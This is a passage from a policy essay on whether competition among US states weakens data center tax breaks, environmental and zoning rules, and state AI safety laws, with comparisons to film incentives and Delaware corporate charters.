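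They also knew little about whether the companies had kept their promises. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the state had audited only 20 of 138 certified data centers and that six of those 20 had broken the terms. At least four had failed to create the required jobs, although the minimum is only 20 for a smaller center and 40 for a larger one. Companies get the exemption immediately and have five years to meet the conditions, so most centers are too new to check. Those that fail have to repay the tax. One company gave up its certification and owed nearly $5.6 million, according to KTTZ (2026), a public radio station in Lubbock.

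Six of the 20 audited centers failed their audits, but the failure rate among all 138 may differ because the audited ones are older and were probably smaller. Unlike the cost forecast, the audits gave legislators evidence that some companies had taken the exemption without providing even a few dozen jobs. Joan Huffman, who chairs the Senate Finance Committee and voted for the exemption in 2013, has promised a bill to reform or repeal it in the session that starts in January.

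### Budgets or power bills

Virginia's legislature had known since 2019 that the exemption returned less than a dollar of state revenue for each dollar waived, and had kept it anyway, so the studies alone don't explain why the reversal came in 2026. The size of the cost and the public's view of data centers both changed within about two years, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the reversal.

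In Ohio and Texas, cost seems to have been the first concern. Ohio's governor paused the program after it cost far more than forecast, and Texas senators called their hearing because costs were rising. Phil King, a Republican on the Texas committee, argued that other residents have to make up whatever tax the data centers don't pay.

Elsewhere, the pressure on data center subsidies came more from anger about electricity, water and land. Holland & Knight's account of the Virginia budget links growing scrutiny of the exemption to worries about grid capacity and electricity rates, and the legislature responded with a tax on electricity. *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched* (Huangpu, 2026) reports that 64 percent of people in a spring poll in Pennsylvania saw data centers as a problem. Legislators in 41 states introduced more than 300 data center bills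 in 2026, nearly twice as many as the year before, and most concerned power, water, health and secrecy rather than tax breaks.

Repealing a sales tax exemption does not directly address power bills, as Katie Blume of Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania told Huangpu. She called repeal "the bare minimum". Legislators may have targeted the tax break because it is the only benefit to data centers that they can remove with a single vote.

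*Beyond Pandering* hypothesizes that incentives win votes only for projects that people think are good, and lose votes for projects they think are bad. That would explain why California, Illinois and Texas all raised their film incentives in 2025, the year before legislators turned against data center exemptions, even though evaluators have criticized both subsidies. A film crew is pleasant to have nearby and leaves after a few weeks. This evidence suggests that legislators acted because of public anger and justified their decision with cost figures that both parties could use. If so, the reversal could weaken when power bills stop rising, regardless of what evaluators conclude.

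### Can a state leave alone?

Industry representatives say that a state can't drop its data center exemption while others keep theirs. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Huangpu and Caruso that ending Pennsylvania's exemption would turn investors away. He told Texas senators that repeal could end their state's rise as the top market for data center construction.

Most states with the biggest data center tax exemptions have so far kept them. Virginia, Texas and Pennsylvania all did so after majorities or senior legislators had turned against the exemptions. Maine, which withdrew completely, is a small market, much like the states that ended film incentives early. Ohio is the main exception. Its exemption was costing more than a billion dollars a year, but even there the governor, who could not run for another term, only paused it.

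A state that ends its exemption while others keep theirs will probably lose some projects, but it will lose money only if the exemption was the reason most of its projects came. Estimates for Georgia and Minnesota put that share well below half. The state could lose more projects than these estimates imply, because almost every rival would still have an exemption. No state has yet been without its exemption long enough to show how many more projects it would lose.

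Ending a subsidy program also gets easier as other states end theirs. Ohio and Illinois paused their programs within days of each other, so neither gave the other much of an advantage, though Indiana and Kentucky still have exemptions. In both of Thom's analyses, states that dropped film incentives made others more likely to do the same. But those states had no agreement to keep their programs closed, so once one reopened, the others had the same reason to bid as before. An agreement between states would be meant to prevent that.

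## Whether competition weakens the rules on data center building

A state that ends its tax break can still compete for data centers by asking less of them. It can approve sites faster, interpret its air rules leniently or let other customers pay for new power lines. Speed may be worth more to a company than the tax break. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million of revenue a year per megawatt, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. If Walczak's $1 billion model center drew 30 megawatts, it would take in about $330 million a year at the middle of that range. If it opened five months late, it would lose nearly as much in revenue as it would pay in sales tax over ten years. This overstates the loss because revenue isn't profit, but it explains why companies care so much about permits.

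Governments could therefore win projects by loosening their rules, but most of those that changed their rules in 2026 tightened them. The clearest exceptions are air permits in Mississippi and zoning in West Virginia.

Studies of film tax incentives give no direct evidence on this question because they measured subsidies, not rules. The closest evidence comes from research on pollution rules.

### When competition produces good rules

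*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) models communities that compete for companies by setting a tax on investment and a limit on pollution. More investment raises local wages. Under the model's conditions, each community charges companies only for the services they use, such as police and fire protection, and picks the pollution limit its residents want after weighing cleaner air against lower wages. Competition does no harm in the model because companies can earn the same return anywhere, so any savings from a looser limit go to local wages.

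The result changes when a community collects more in taxes from companies than it spends on services for them. Suppose a looser rule on diesel generators would save data centers $3 million a year, which would end up in local wages, and would do $5 million a year of harm to residents. The county keeps the strict rule, which is also best for the nation. But if the looser rule would also attract a center that pays the county $4 million a year more in property tax than it costs in services, the county gains $7 million by loosening the rule, which outweighs the $5 million of harm. The nation loses $2 million, because the center would have paid similar taxes somewhere else.

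On this reasoning, counties should be the most tempted to loosen their rules, since they collect most of the tax that data centers pay.

*Environmental Federalism*, a survey of the research (Millimet 2013), lists the model's other conditions. There must be many communities, none large enough to affect what investors earn. Pollution must not cross borders, and officials must know what is good for residents and pursue it. Data centers don't meet some of these conditions, because a handful of companies do most of the building and exhaust from the data centers' power plants can drift into the next state.

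The law professor Richard Revesz argued in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997) that rules don't necessarily become lax when the conditions for efficient competition between states aren't met. A company with market power can extract rules that are too lax, but a state with market power can impose rules that are too strict. Amazon or Meta may have such power over a rural county, and northern Virginia, with its fiber network, may have it over colocation companies.

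Revesz also doubts that federal minimum standards would fix a race to the bottom. If Congress set one air standard for every data center's generators, a state that wanted more data centers could offer bigger tax breaks or relax some other rule instead. Revesz argues that the federal government would have to take over every decision about rules, taxes and spending to end the competition.

He makes an exception for pollution that crosses state lines, where he thinks the case for federal regulation is compelling. Even there, a badly designed rule can make matters worse. The Clean Air Act limited pollution in the air near the ground, so states had a reason to encourage tall smokestacks that carried the pollution away. The country had two stacks over 500 feet high in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

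Swire, one of the scholars Revesz was answering, also argues for federal rules because national politics may protect the environment better than state politics. Revesz replied that industry lobbyists have the same advantage in Washington as in a state capital, because each person who breathes the air has only a small stake in any one rule.

### What tests of the theory found

Economists and political scientists test for a regulatory race by looking at which states respond to their rivals. Suppose one state inspects each coal mine 12 times a year and a competing state inspects each mine 8 times. If the states copied each other, both might move toward 10. In a race to the bottom, the stricter state would drop toward 8 and the laxer one would stay at 8.

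Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found a race-to-the-bottom pattern in surface mining enforcement. States that were stricter than their regional competitors eased enforcement, but competitors' behavior had no significant effect on laxer states. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, found that in enforcing air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000, states clearly reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but not in the one-sided way the theory predicts.

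*The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, a later paper by Konisky and Woods, covers 35 years of mining and air pollution enforcement and finds the one-sided pattern in both. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. The air pollution finding reverses Konisky's earlier result, either because competition became harsher after 2000 or because a longer record makes the pattern easier to detect. I give the newer result more weight because it covers more than twice as many years.

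These studies measure enforcement because federal law sets the standards. That fits Revesz's warning in one respect, since states that can't lower a standard can still inspect less. Competition seems to affect state laws too. Many states forbid their environmental agencies to set stricter pollution limits than federal law requires, and Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that these bans spread partly because states were competing with their neighbors and with economically similar states.

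*Chasing the Smokestack* (Fredriksson, List and Millimet, 2003) notes that most such tests look at one policy at a time. A test of air rules alone would miss a state that responds to its neighbor's lax permits by cutting taxes.

It is hard to know how far these results apply to data centers. Data centers bring far fewer jobs than mines and factories did, so states have less reason to relax enforcement to attract them. But a company training AI models can choose among many sites, while a mine has to be where the coal is.

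### Zoning and local refusals

A data center can be built only where the local zoning code allows it. Until recently, many codes did not mention data centers, so developers could often build them "by right", meaning that staff approve any project that meets the code without a public hearing.

Local governments have been closing that gap quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* reviews 42 local measures, one from 2022, two from 2024, six from 2025 and 33 from 2026. The list is a sample, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the total number of measures. Local governments changed their zoning in 23 of the 42 cases, typically by classifying data centers as industrial and requiring a public hearing for each one. Loudoun County, Virginia, did this in 2025. Another 14 measures were moratoriums, temporary bans that give officials time to write permanent rules.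 Denver's council adopted one unanimously in May 2026.

States can also overrule local governments. West Virginia did so in April 2025 with House Bill 2014, which stops counties and cities from enforcing their zoning and noise ordinances against large data centers that the state has certified. This is close to what the race theory predicts for a state that has struggled to attract technology companies and borders the country's largest data center market.

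A Maryland case that looks similar is weaker evidence. Frederick County's council had approved a 2,614-acre zone for data centers, and opponents sought a November 2026 referendum to cancel it. The state's highest court blocked the vote because zoning ordinances are not subject to referendums there and the ballot question was unclear. The court left a local approval in place rather than overriding a local refusal, and it was interpreting existing law.

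New York went furthest in the other direction. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium on data center permits. New York and West Virginia had the same unconditional sales tax exemption, so a state's tax breaks are a poor guide to how it will regulate data centers.

### Air permits for gas turbines

Some companies don't want to wait years for a grid connection, so they generate their own power with gas turbines, which need air permits. The best-known case involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought in 2026 and now runs as SpaceXAI. Its Colossus 2 data center, where it trains the Grok chatbot, is in Memphis, Tennessee, just north of the state line. Most of the turbines that power it are across the line in Southaven, Mississippi.

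Mississippi regulators decided that portable turbines could run for up to a year without an air permit. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) reported in February that xAI was still running turbines in defiance of federal rules. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) put the number of turbines without federal permits at 59. State regulators counted 69 that month, more than double what the company had acknowledged. Together they could produce about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes. One neighbor told Gaffney that a constant drone keeps her children awake.

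The NAACP sued in April. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. On October 30 the judge refused, finding that building the plant had likely broken Mississippi's own air rules, although the state's regulators had allowed it (Daily Memphian, *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed*). The ruling also confirmed that the NAACP has the right to sue (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). Less than two weeks later, the state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

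This is the strongest example of a state interpreting its rules in a data center's favor. Loynds (2026), in *Elon Musk's Gas-Powered xAI Data Centers Are Running Into A Big Problem*, calls the turbines' location on the Mississippi side convenient. But the location alone doesn't show that Tennessee would have refused them, or that Mississippi's regulators were trying to compete with Tennessee. They may simply have wanted the investment. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, which uses a survey of state environmental managers, found that regulators are sensitive to how their decisions affect industry. That sensitivity could lead them to interpret rules favorably even without a rival state.

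The case does show that a company can change regulators by moving only part of a project. A data center needs land, fiber and a large building, but its generators can go a short distance away, under another state's rules. Power companies appear to use borders too. *Downwind and Out* found that major air polluters in the United States are strategically located where their pollution leaves the county or state.

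The Southaven case also shows the limits of a federal minimum. The Clean Air Act already applied there, but the state decided what counted as portable, the federal government sided with the company, and enforcement came through a private lawsuit.

### Water

Data centers use water mainly for cooling, and most of them buy it from the local utility. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data center in Georgia may need as much as 25 percent of a community's supply. The state's environmental agency considers the water sources south of metropolitan Atlanta too small to supply much water to cities and industry, yet companies often choose sites there. Experts who met in Atlanta in November 2025 suggested caps on water use during droughts, higher prices for the largest users and public reports of each center's use.

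Georgia is therefore lax on water mostly because of rules it never wrote. A state in that position can attract data centers without loosening any rules, so a study of rule changes alone would not detect the laxity.

Efforts to tighten the rules are easier to date. In June 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott said he would ask the legislature to require water-efficient cooling in new data centers, according to the policy tracking firm MultiState. Illinois's governor asked lawmakers to consider water permits. In November, Mississippi, which had let the turbines run, released details of penalties against SpaceXAI for starting construction in Southaven without water permits.

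The company had told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). At Cleanview's rate, a data center using a tenth of the Southaven plant's capacity would take in that much in little more than a day. A company in a hurry might accept a fine of that size in order to start building early.

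### Secret negotiations

Officials who sign a nondisclosure agreement with a developer can weaken public oversight without changing any law. Residents may then learn about a project only after the main terms are settled. Secrecy also helps the company bargain, because two counties negotiating for the same data center can't compare what the company has asked of each.

The Federation of American Scientists had trouble finding contracts between data center developers and local governments, partly because of confidentiality agreements, and had to file public records requests. It eventually compared ten contracts. The only well-known one was from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where the developers agreed in late 2025 to pay $20 million, half to a foundation and half to a clean energy fund. A county that has seen the Lancaster contract knows what it can ask for, but nearly all the local officials the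 federation interviewed said they had no organized way to learn from others who had been through the same negotiations.

Governor Bob Ferguson's 2027–29 budget proposal will include the plan to end Washington's last exemption. The plan would also prohibit state and local agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers, Robinson reports, and require operators to publish their water and energy use. Frederick County has already published its agreement with its developer for public comment.

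### Who pays for power lines and plants

Suppose a utility spends $500 million on equipment for a data center that promises to buy power for 30 years but closes after 10. If the data center's bills paid off the equipment in equal yearly amounts, about $333 million would remain, and the utility would try to recover it from its other customers. Some states have pursued minimum bills and long-term contracts to prevent this.

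Rogers and colleagues warn that without clear standards, Georgia could shift part of these costs onto households and small businesses. Here again a rule is missing rather than loosened, but the cost shift would still work as a subsidy, and it may never appear in the state budget.

Most state action in 2026 moved toward stricter rules. Ten of the 12 state bills and executive orders that the Federation of American Scientists reviewed try to keep data centers from passing their costs on to others, through separate electricity rates, required reports or environmental reviews. In June, Texas Governor Greg Abbott directed the state's utility regulators to make data centers pay for their own grid connections and equipment. He also wants new centers to add generating capacity and keep a set distance from their neighbors.

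Texas has the second-highest concentration of data centers in the country and has competed hard for them. Abbott did not propose a moratorium and still talks of encouraging growth, but he wants to repeal the sales tax exemption while tightening the rules. Illinois and Washington are also trying to cut tax breaks and tighten rules together. A state mainly worried about losing projects would be expected to ease its rules to make up for a smaller tax break, so this suggests that the three governors currently worry more about voters than about rival states.

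### The votes of 2026

By the time Brookings published its 2026 brief on data center jobs, more than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums on data centers, and legislators in 41 states had introduced more than 300 data center bills. On June 2, voters in Monterey Park, California, became the first in the country to ban data centers by ballot, with 86 percent in favor. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent voted to require a public vote before the city offers a developer any tax incentive.

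On November 3 there were 41 local measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count, which Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) relayed. CNBC described them all as restrictions on construction, but some would have helped developers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts the results for the election reference site Ballotpedia:

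| What the measure would have done | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban data centers entirely | 5 | Passed |
| Ban some, such as the largest | 12 | Passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Passed |
| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Passed |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Failed |
| Allow data centers on certain land, or keep the terms of a negotiation | 6 | Failed |
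| Require a review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

Harwood was the only place where voters sided with developers. Six earlier local votes in 2026 had all gone against data centers.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes and that 71 percent of respondents in a state poll the month before favored a temporary ban on new data centers. The poll matters because opponents gather signatures where a project has angered people, so the result in 40 of the 41 votes is little evidence about towns that never held one. Nine of the measures also had no legal force.

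Even with those reservations, the votes are hard to reconcile with a race to the bottom. In the Oates and Schwab model, a county that can earn a lot from taxing data centers will accept too much pollution, but many local governments gave up that revenue in 2026. Revesz expected people like these voters to lose to organized industry because each had only a small stake, but living next to a data center evidently gives people a large enough stake to vote on the issue.

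Competition could also make the rules too strict. Swire's 1996 article describes both a race to laxity and a "race to undesirability," in which places tighten their rules to push unwanted facilities onto someone else. A town that bans data centers can still use websites and AI services that run in other towns. If every town reasons this way, there may be too few sites, or the sites may end up where people have the least power to object.

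### Whether strict places push projects elsewhere

Stricter air rules move factories. Since 1972 the federal government has classified each county by whether it meets national air standards, and counties that fail face tighter regulation. One study that Millimet describes found that failing counties got 26 to 45 percent fewer new plants in four polluting industries, including chemicals and plastics. Another found that failing counties lost about 600,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987 compared with the others. Any job that moved from a failing county to a passing one counts twice in that comparison, so the national loss was probably smaller.

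Studies before the late 1990s had mostly found little effect. Millimet attributes the change in findings to better data and to methods that account for other differences between strict and lax places.

There is no evidence of that quality for data centers. Data Center Watch, a tracking group cited by Rogers and colleagues, estimates that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025, but that total doesn't show how many projects moved elsewhere. Critics of Colorado's clean power bill predicted that data centers would go to Wyoming, and a Washington senator says his state is driving business away, but these are claims by people who oppose the rules.

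In Georgia, Atlanta tightened its zoning for data centers in 2024 and again in 2025. Neighboring Clayton County acted in 2025, and DeKalb County, Athens-Clarke County, Camden County and Statesboro followed in 2026. Developers turned away from Atlanta may have gone to the surrounding counties, which then tightened their own rules. But a building boom that reached the counties at different times could produce the same sequence, and it may better explain the change in Camden County, which is on the coast, far from Atlanta.

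A better test would compare applications in counties just outside a ban with applications in similar counties farther away, before and after the ban. If the nearby counties gained more applications, the ban moved projects. Bans from 2026 are too recent for this test, and the effect will depend on the type of rule. A developer can wait out a six-month pause in Maine, but it has no reason to stay in an Ohio town with a permanent ban. Its next site may be only a few miles away, since Ohio's bans cover single towns and the same power lines and fiber serve the surrounding land.

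## Whether competition weakens state laws on AI developers

A data center developer can avoid an Ohio town's ban by building a few miles away, but an AI company can't avoid California's AI safety law by moving its offices to Texas, because the law covers anyone who trains a large enough model. Most of the main state AI laws work similarly, so a state risks less by passing one than by taxing servers. Companies have threatened to leave over these laws anyway, and several states have weakened them.

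### Laws that follow the customer

Suppose OpenAI moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin. California's workplace laws would no longer cover the employees who moved. But OpenAI would still sell ChatGPT to Californians, so it would still have to follow the state's rules on AI products. (It would save little corporate income tax either, because California taxes most companies according to their sales in the state.)

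Location-based laws, such as workplace and zoning laws, apply to people and buildings in the state. Market-based laws apply to what a company sells there, so the company can escape them only by giving up its customers in the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court gave states considerable freedom to pass market-based laws. The Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

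Giving up a state's customers usually costs an AI developer far more than complying with the state's law. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A developer with $10 billion in annual US sales would lose about $4 billion a year by leaving all three. Colorado has about 2 percent of the national economy, so leaving it would cost the same company around $200 million a year. A threat to withdraw is therefore more credible when the state is small.

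| Law | Companies covered | What moving offices would change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in revenue | Little | In force since January 2026 |
| California, AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | Nothing | In force since January 2026 |
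| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers whose models operate in New York | Nothing while New Yorkers use the model | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models | Little | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Texas, HB 149 | Companies that do business in Texas or whose AI Texans use | Nothing | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Companies doing business in Colorado that make or use software for decisions on jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Nothing for sellers; employers would escape for jobs they moved | Takes effect in January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

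California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses, regardless of where the company is. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. Moving might weaken one part of the law, its whistleblower protections. These are in the Labor Code, which generally covers people who work in California, so a company could perhaps avoid them by moving its safety researchers to another state.

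Market-based laws are weakest for models that a company uses only internally. New York's law would probably not reach a model that a company trains and uses only in Texas. SB 53 does cover internal use, because its coverage depends on training rather than sales, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks of that use. But if nobody in California built, bought or used the model, a court might question California's right to regulate it.

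### The studios that threatened to leave Georgia

In May 2019 Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, signed a law banning most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. The law applied only in Georgia, so a studio could keep its crew from being subject to it by filming elsewhere. Netflix said it would rethink its entire investment in Georgia if the law took effect, and Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, said it would be very difficult to keep filming there. A few productions left at once, including the comedy *Barb and Star Go to Vista Del Mar* and the Amazon series *The Power*.

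Courts blocked the law until July 2022, when a federal appeals court let it take effect. By then the big studios had stopped talking about leaving. Disney and Netflix offered to pay for employees to travel for abortions, and Netflix later shot the last season of *Stranger Things* around Atlanta.

Productions spent $2.9 billion in Georgia in fiscal 2019 and a record $4.4 billion in fiscal 2022, according to the state. They spent $4.1 billion in fiscal 2023, the first year under the abortion law. Spending dropped to $2.6 billion in fiscal 2024, but writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023, and studios were moving work to Britain and other countries. The abortion law may have contributed to the drop, but the drop's timing fits the strikes much better.

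Staying in Georgia was cheaper for most studios. A production that spends $50 million there can earn a credit of up to $15 million, and the state already has stages and trained crews. Another state might match the credit, but the studio would still have to find stages and crews.

An earlier threat did work. In 2016 Disney and its subsidiary Marvel said they would film elsewhere if Georgia adopted a bill that critics said would allow discrimination against gay people, and Governor Nathan Deal vetoed it. Deal had other reasons for the veto, including opposition from many large employers. Still, a studio loses almost nothing by making a threat before a governor decides, and the governor can't easily tell whether the studio would carry it out.

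### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California's SB 1047 gave AI companies a similar opportunity in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the attorney general sue them over catastrophes that resulted from careless safety practices. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill would apply to companies wherever they had their headquarters.

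Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. Meta, Google and several California Democrats in Congress made other arguments against the bill. A threat to leave the state may have influenced Newsom, but the veto is not good evidence that one did.

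Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". It does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down. It requires large developers to follow their own safety plans but lets them decide how strict those plans are.

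No leading AI developer has moved its headquarters out of California because of SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are still there. The closest case is xAI, whose new owner, SpaceX, has its headquarters in Texas. But Elon Musk announced SpaceX's departure from California in 2024 over a law about schools and gender identity, and he supported SB 1047, an earlier California bill to regulate AI developers.

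Companies have instead spent money on lawsuits and elections. xAI sued California in late 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data. That same year, AI investors and executives started a political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. This is what one would expect if a company cannot escape a state's law by moving its office.

Wealthy Californians responded differently to a proposed tax on billionaires, which would apply only to people living in the state on January 1, 2026. Google's founders reportedly moved some of their business entities out of California before that date. The tax would depend on where they lived, so moving could save them billions.

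### New York, Texas and Colorado

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version, close to California's SB 53, and signed it in December. The final act drops the ban on risky releases and lowers the largest fine to $3 million, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California does.

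Hochul had a reason to copy California that was unrelated to attracting companies. MultiState had pointed out in October that if the two states' laws matched, both might better withstand federal attempts to override them.

A 2024 draft bill in Texas, much like Colorado's law, would have made companies guard against discrimination by AI in hiring, lending and other important decisions. After business groups objected, the legislature passed a far narrower law in 2025. It mainly forbids developing or using AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

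Colorado took the longest to weaken its law. Governor Jared Polis signed the original AI Act in May 2024, and it was due to take effect in February 2026. The legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026, and Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, so the original never took effect. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) reports that the replacement dropped the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programs and the annual impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when software helps decide something important about them. People who get a bad result can correct their data and ask for a human to review the decision where that is commercially reasonable.

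Colorado's replacement of its AI law is the best evidence for the claim that companies can frighten a state into loosening its rules. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the original law would lead companies to avoid doing business in Colorado. Leaving the market is the only kind of exit that works against such a law, and it costs companies least in a small state. But Colorado faced other pressures at the same time. A December 2025 executive order by President Donald Trump singled out the law as excessive. In April 2026 xAI sued to overturn it, and the Justice Department joined on xAI's side. That suit could also delay the replacement, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

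Palantir, a large technology company that sells data analysis software, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in February 2026 without publicly giving a reason. If it moved because of Colorado's AI law, the move achieved little. The law's replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers anyone "doing business in Colorado" and counts a job applicant who lives in the state as a protected consumer.

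Companies sometimes withhold a product from a state. In 2018 Google left Illinois and Texas out of a feature that matched selfies to paintings, apparently because both states restrict the collection of face data. The feature was free, so Google lost little by withholding it. A developer that withheld its main chatbot from California would lose far more.

### Looser rules as an attraction

Some states advertise lighter regulation. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision while the state relaxes some of its rules. Utah set one up in 2024, and ElizaChat, a mental health app for teenagers, was an early participant. Texas included a sandbox of up to 36 months in its 2025 law, and Delaware began planning one for AI agents the same year.

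Sandboxes are also market-based, which limits what they can attract. A San Francisco company can test a product on patients in Utah while its engineers stay in San Francisco. Utah gains early access to the product and perhaps a few jobs, but the company has little reason to move its headquarters. If it later sells the product in California, it must follow California's rules.

Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law, the first of its kind, allows the government to restrict the private ownership or use of computers only when the restriction is narrow and serves a compelling interest in public health or safety. The law protects equipment in Montana, so it could help attract data centers. But a Montana developer that sells to New Yorkers would still have to follow the RAISE Act.

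A liability shield protects a company from some lawsuits, usually if it has taken certain precautions. Texas gives companies a defense if they follow a recognized risk management framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Courts often apply the law of the place where someone was hurt, so one state's shield may give a company little protection from claims by people hurt in another.

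In 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published safety reports. Despite OpenAI's support for these looser rules, the legislature instead passed SB 315, which requires outside audits.

### Whether the laws are getting weaker or stricter

People who think states are racing to the bottom can point to four states that retreated from stricter laws or proposals in two years. California's governor vetoed a strict bill and the state then passed a mild one, New York cut its penalties, Texas dropped most of its draft bill, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

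However, the law is stricter almost everywhere than it was in 2024. No state then had a safety law for the most advanced models, and three have since enacted one. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Illinois modeled its law largely on California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and became the first state to require outside audits. The audits only check whether a company follows its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company with a weak plan could pass.

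The political scientist David Vogel called this kind of spread the "California effect" in the 1990s, after car makers built cars to California's emission limits and other states adopted the same limits. The effect depends on a large market and on products that are expensive to make in several versions. AI developers generally train one model and sell it everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

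Industry groups see a patchwork of state laws that companies must track and reconcile. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "patchwork" in discussing the Illinois law, but Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same law as harmonized with the other two state laws.

The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on whether the laws conflict or merely differ in strictness. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets New York's deadline and, except in emergencies, California's, so it needs only one reporting system for both. The laws on the most advanced models also cover only a few companies, all of which can afford lawyers. Laws like Colorado's cover banks, landlords, insurers and employers, many of them small, and states can define an important decision differently. The complaint about a patchwork is much stronger for these laws,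 which states have also cut back most.

Legislators may weaken a bill because they fear losing companies, even if no company could benefit by leaving. The evidence for that fear is mostly what companies said before the bills were weakened. The bills also faced cost objections, lawsuits and opposition from the White House, so competition can't explain all of the weakening and may explain little of it.

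### Delaware and company charters

Lawyers had a similar argument about company charters 50 years ago. American courts settle disputes between shareholders and managers under the law of the state where the company is incorporated. A firm with all its staff in California can incorporate in Delaware by filing some paperwork. About two thirds of the 500 largest American companies are Delaware corporations. Taxes and fees from Delaware corporations supply roughly a quarter of the state's budget.

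William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware was leading a race to the bottom. Managers decide where to incorporate, so a state that wants incorporation fees has a reason to protect managers from shareholders. Cary proposed federal minimum standards for large public companies.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the case for a race to the top in the 1980s and 1990s. Suppose Delaware law let managers divert $20 million from a company worth $1 billion. Investors would pay about 2 percent less for its shares, and the company would find it harder to raise money. Managers therefore have a reason to choose laws that investors like. Studies gave Romano some support, finding that share prices tended to rise or hold steady when companies announced a move to Delaware. But companies often move when they are planning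 an acquisition or some other change, so the price may reflect that news instead. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, argued that investors' influence is weakest on rules about takeovers, where managers may lose their jobs.

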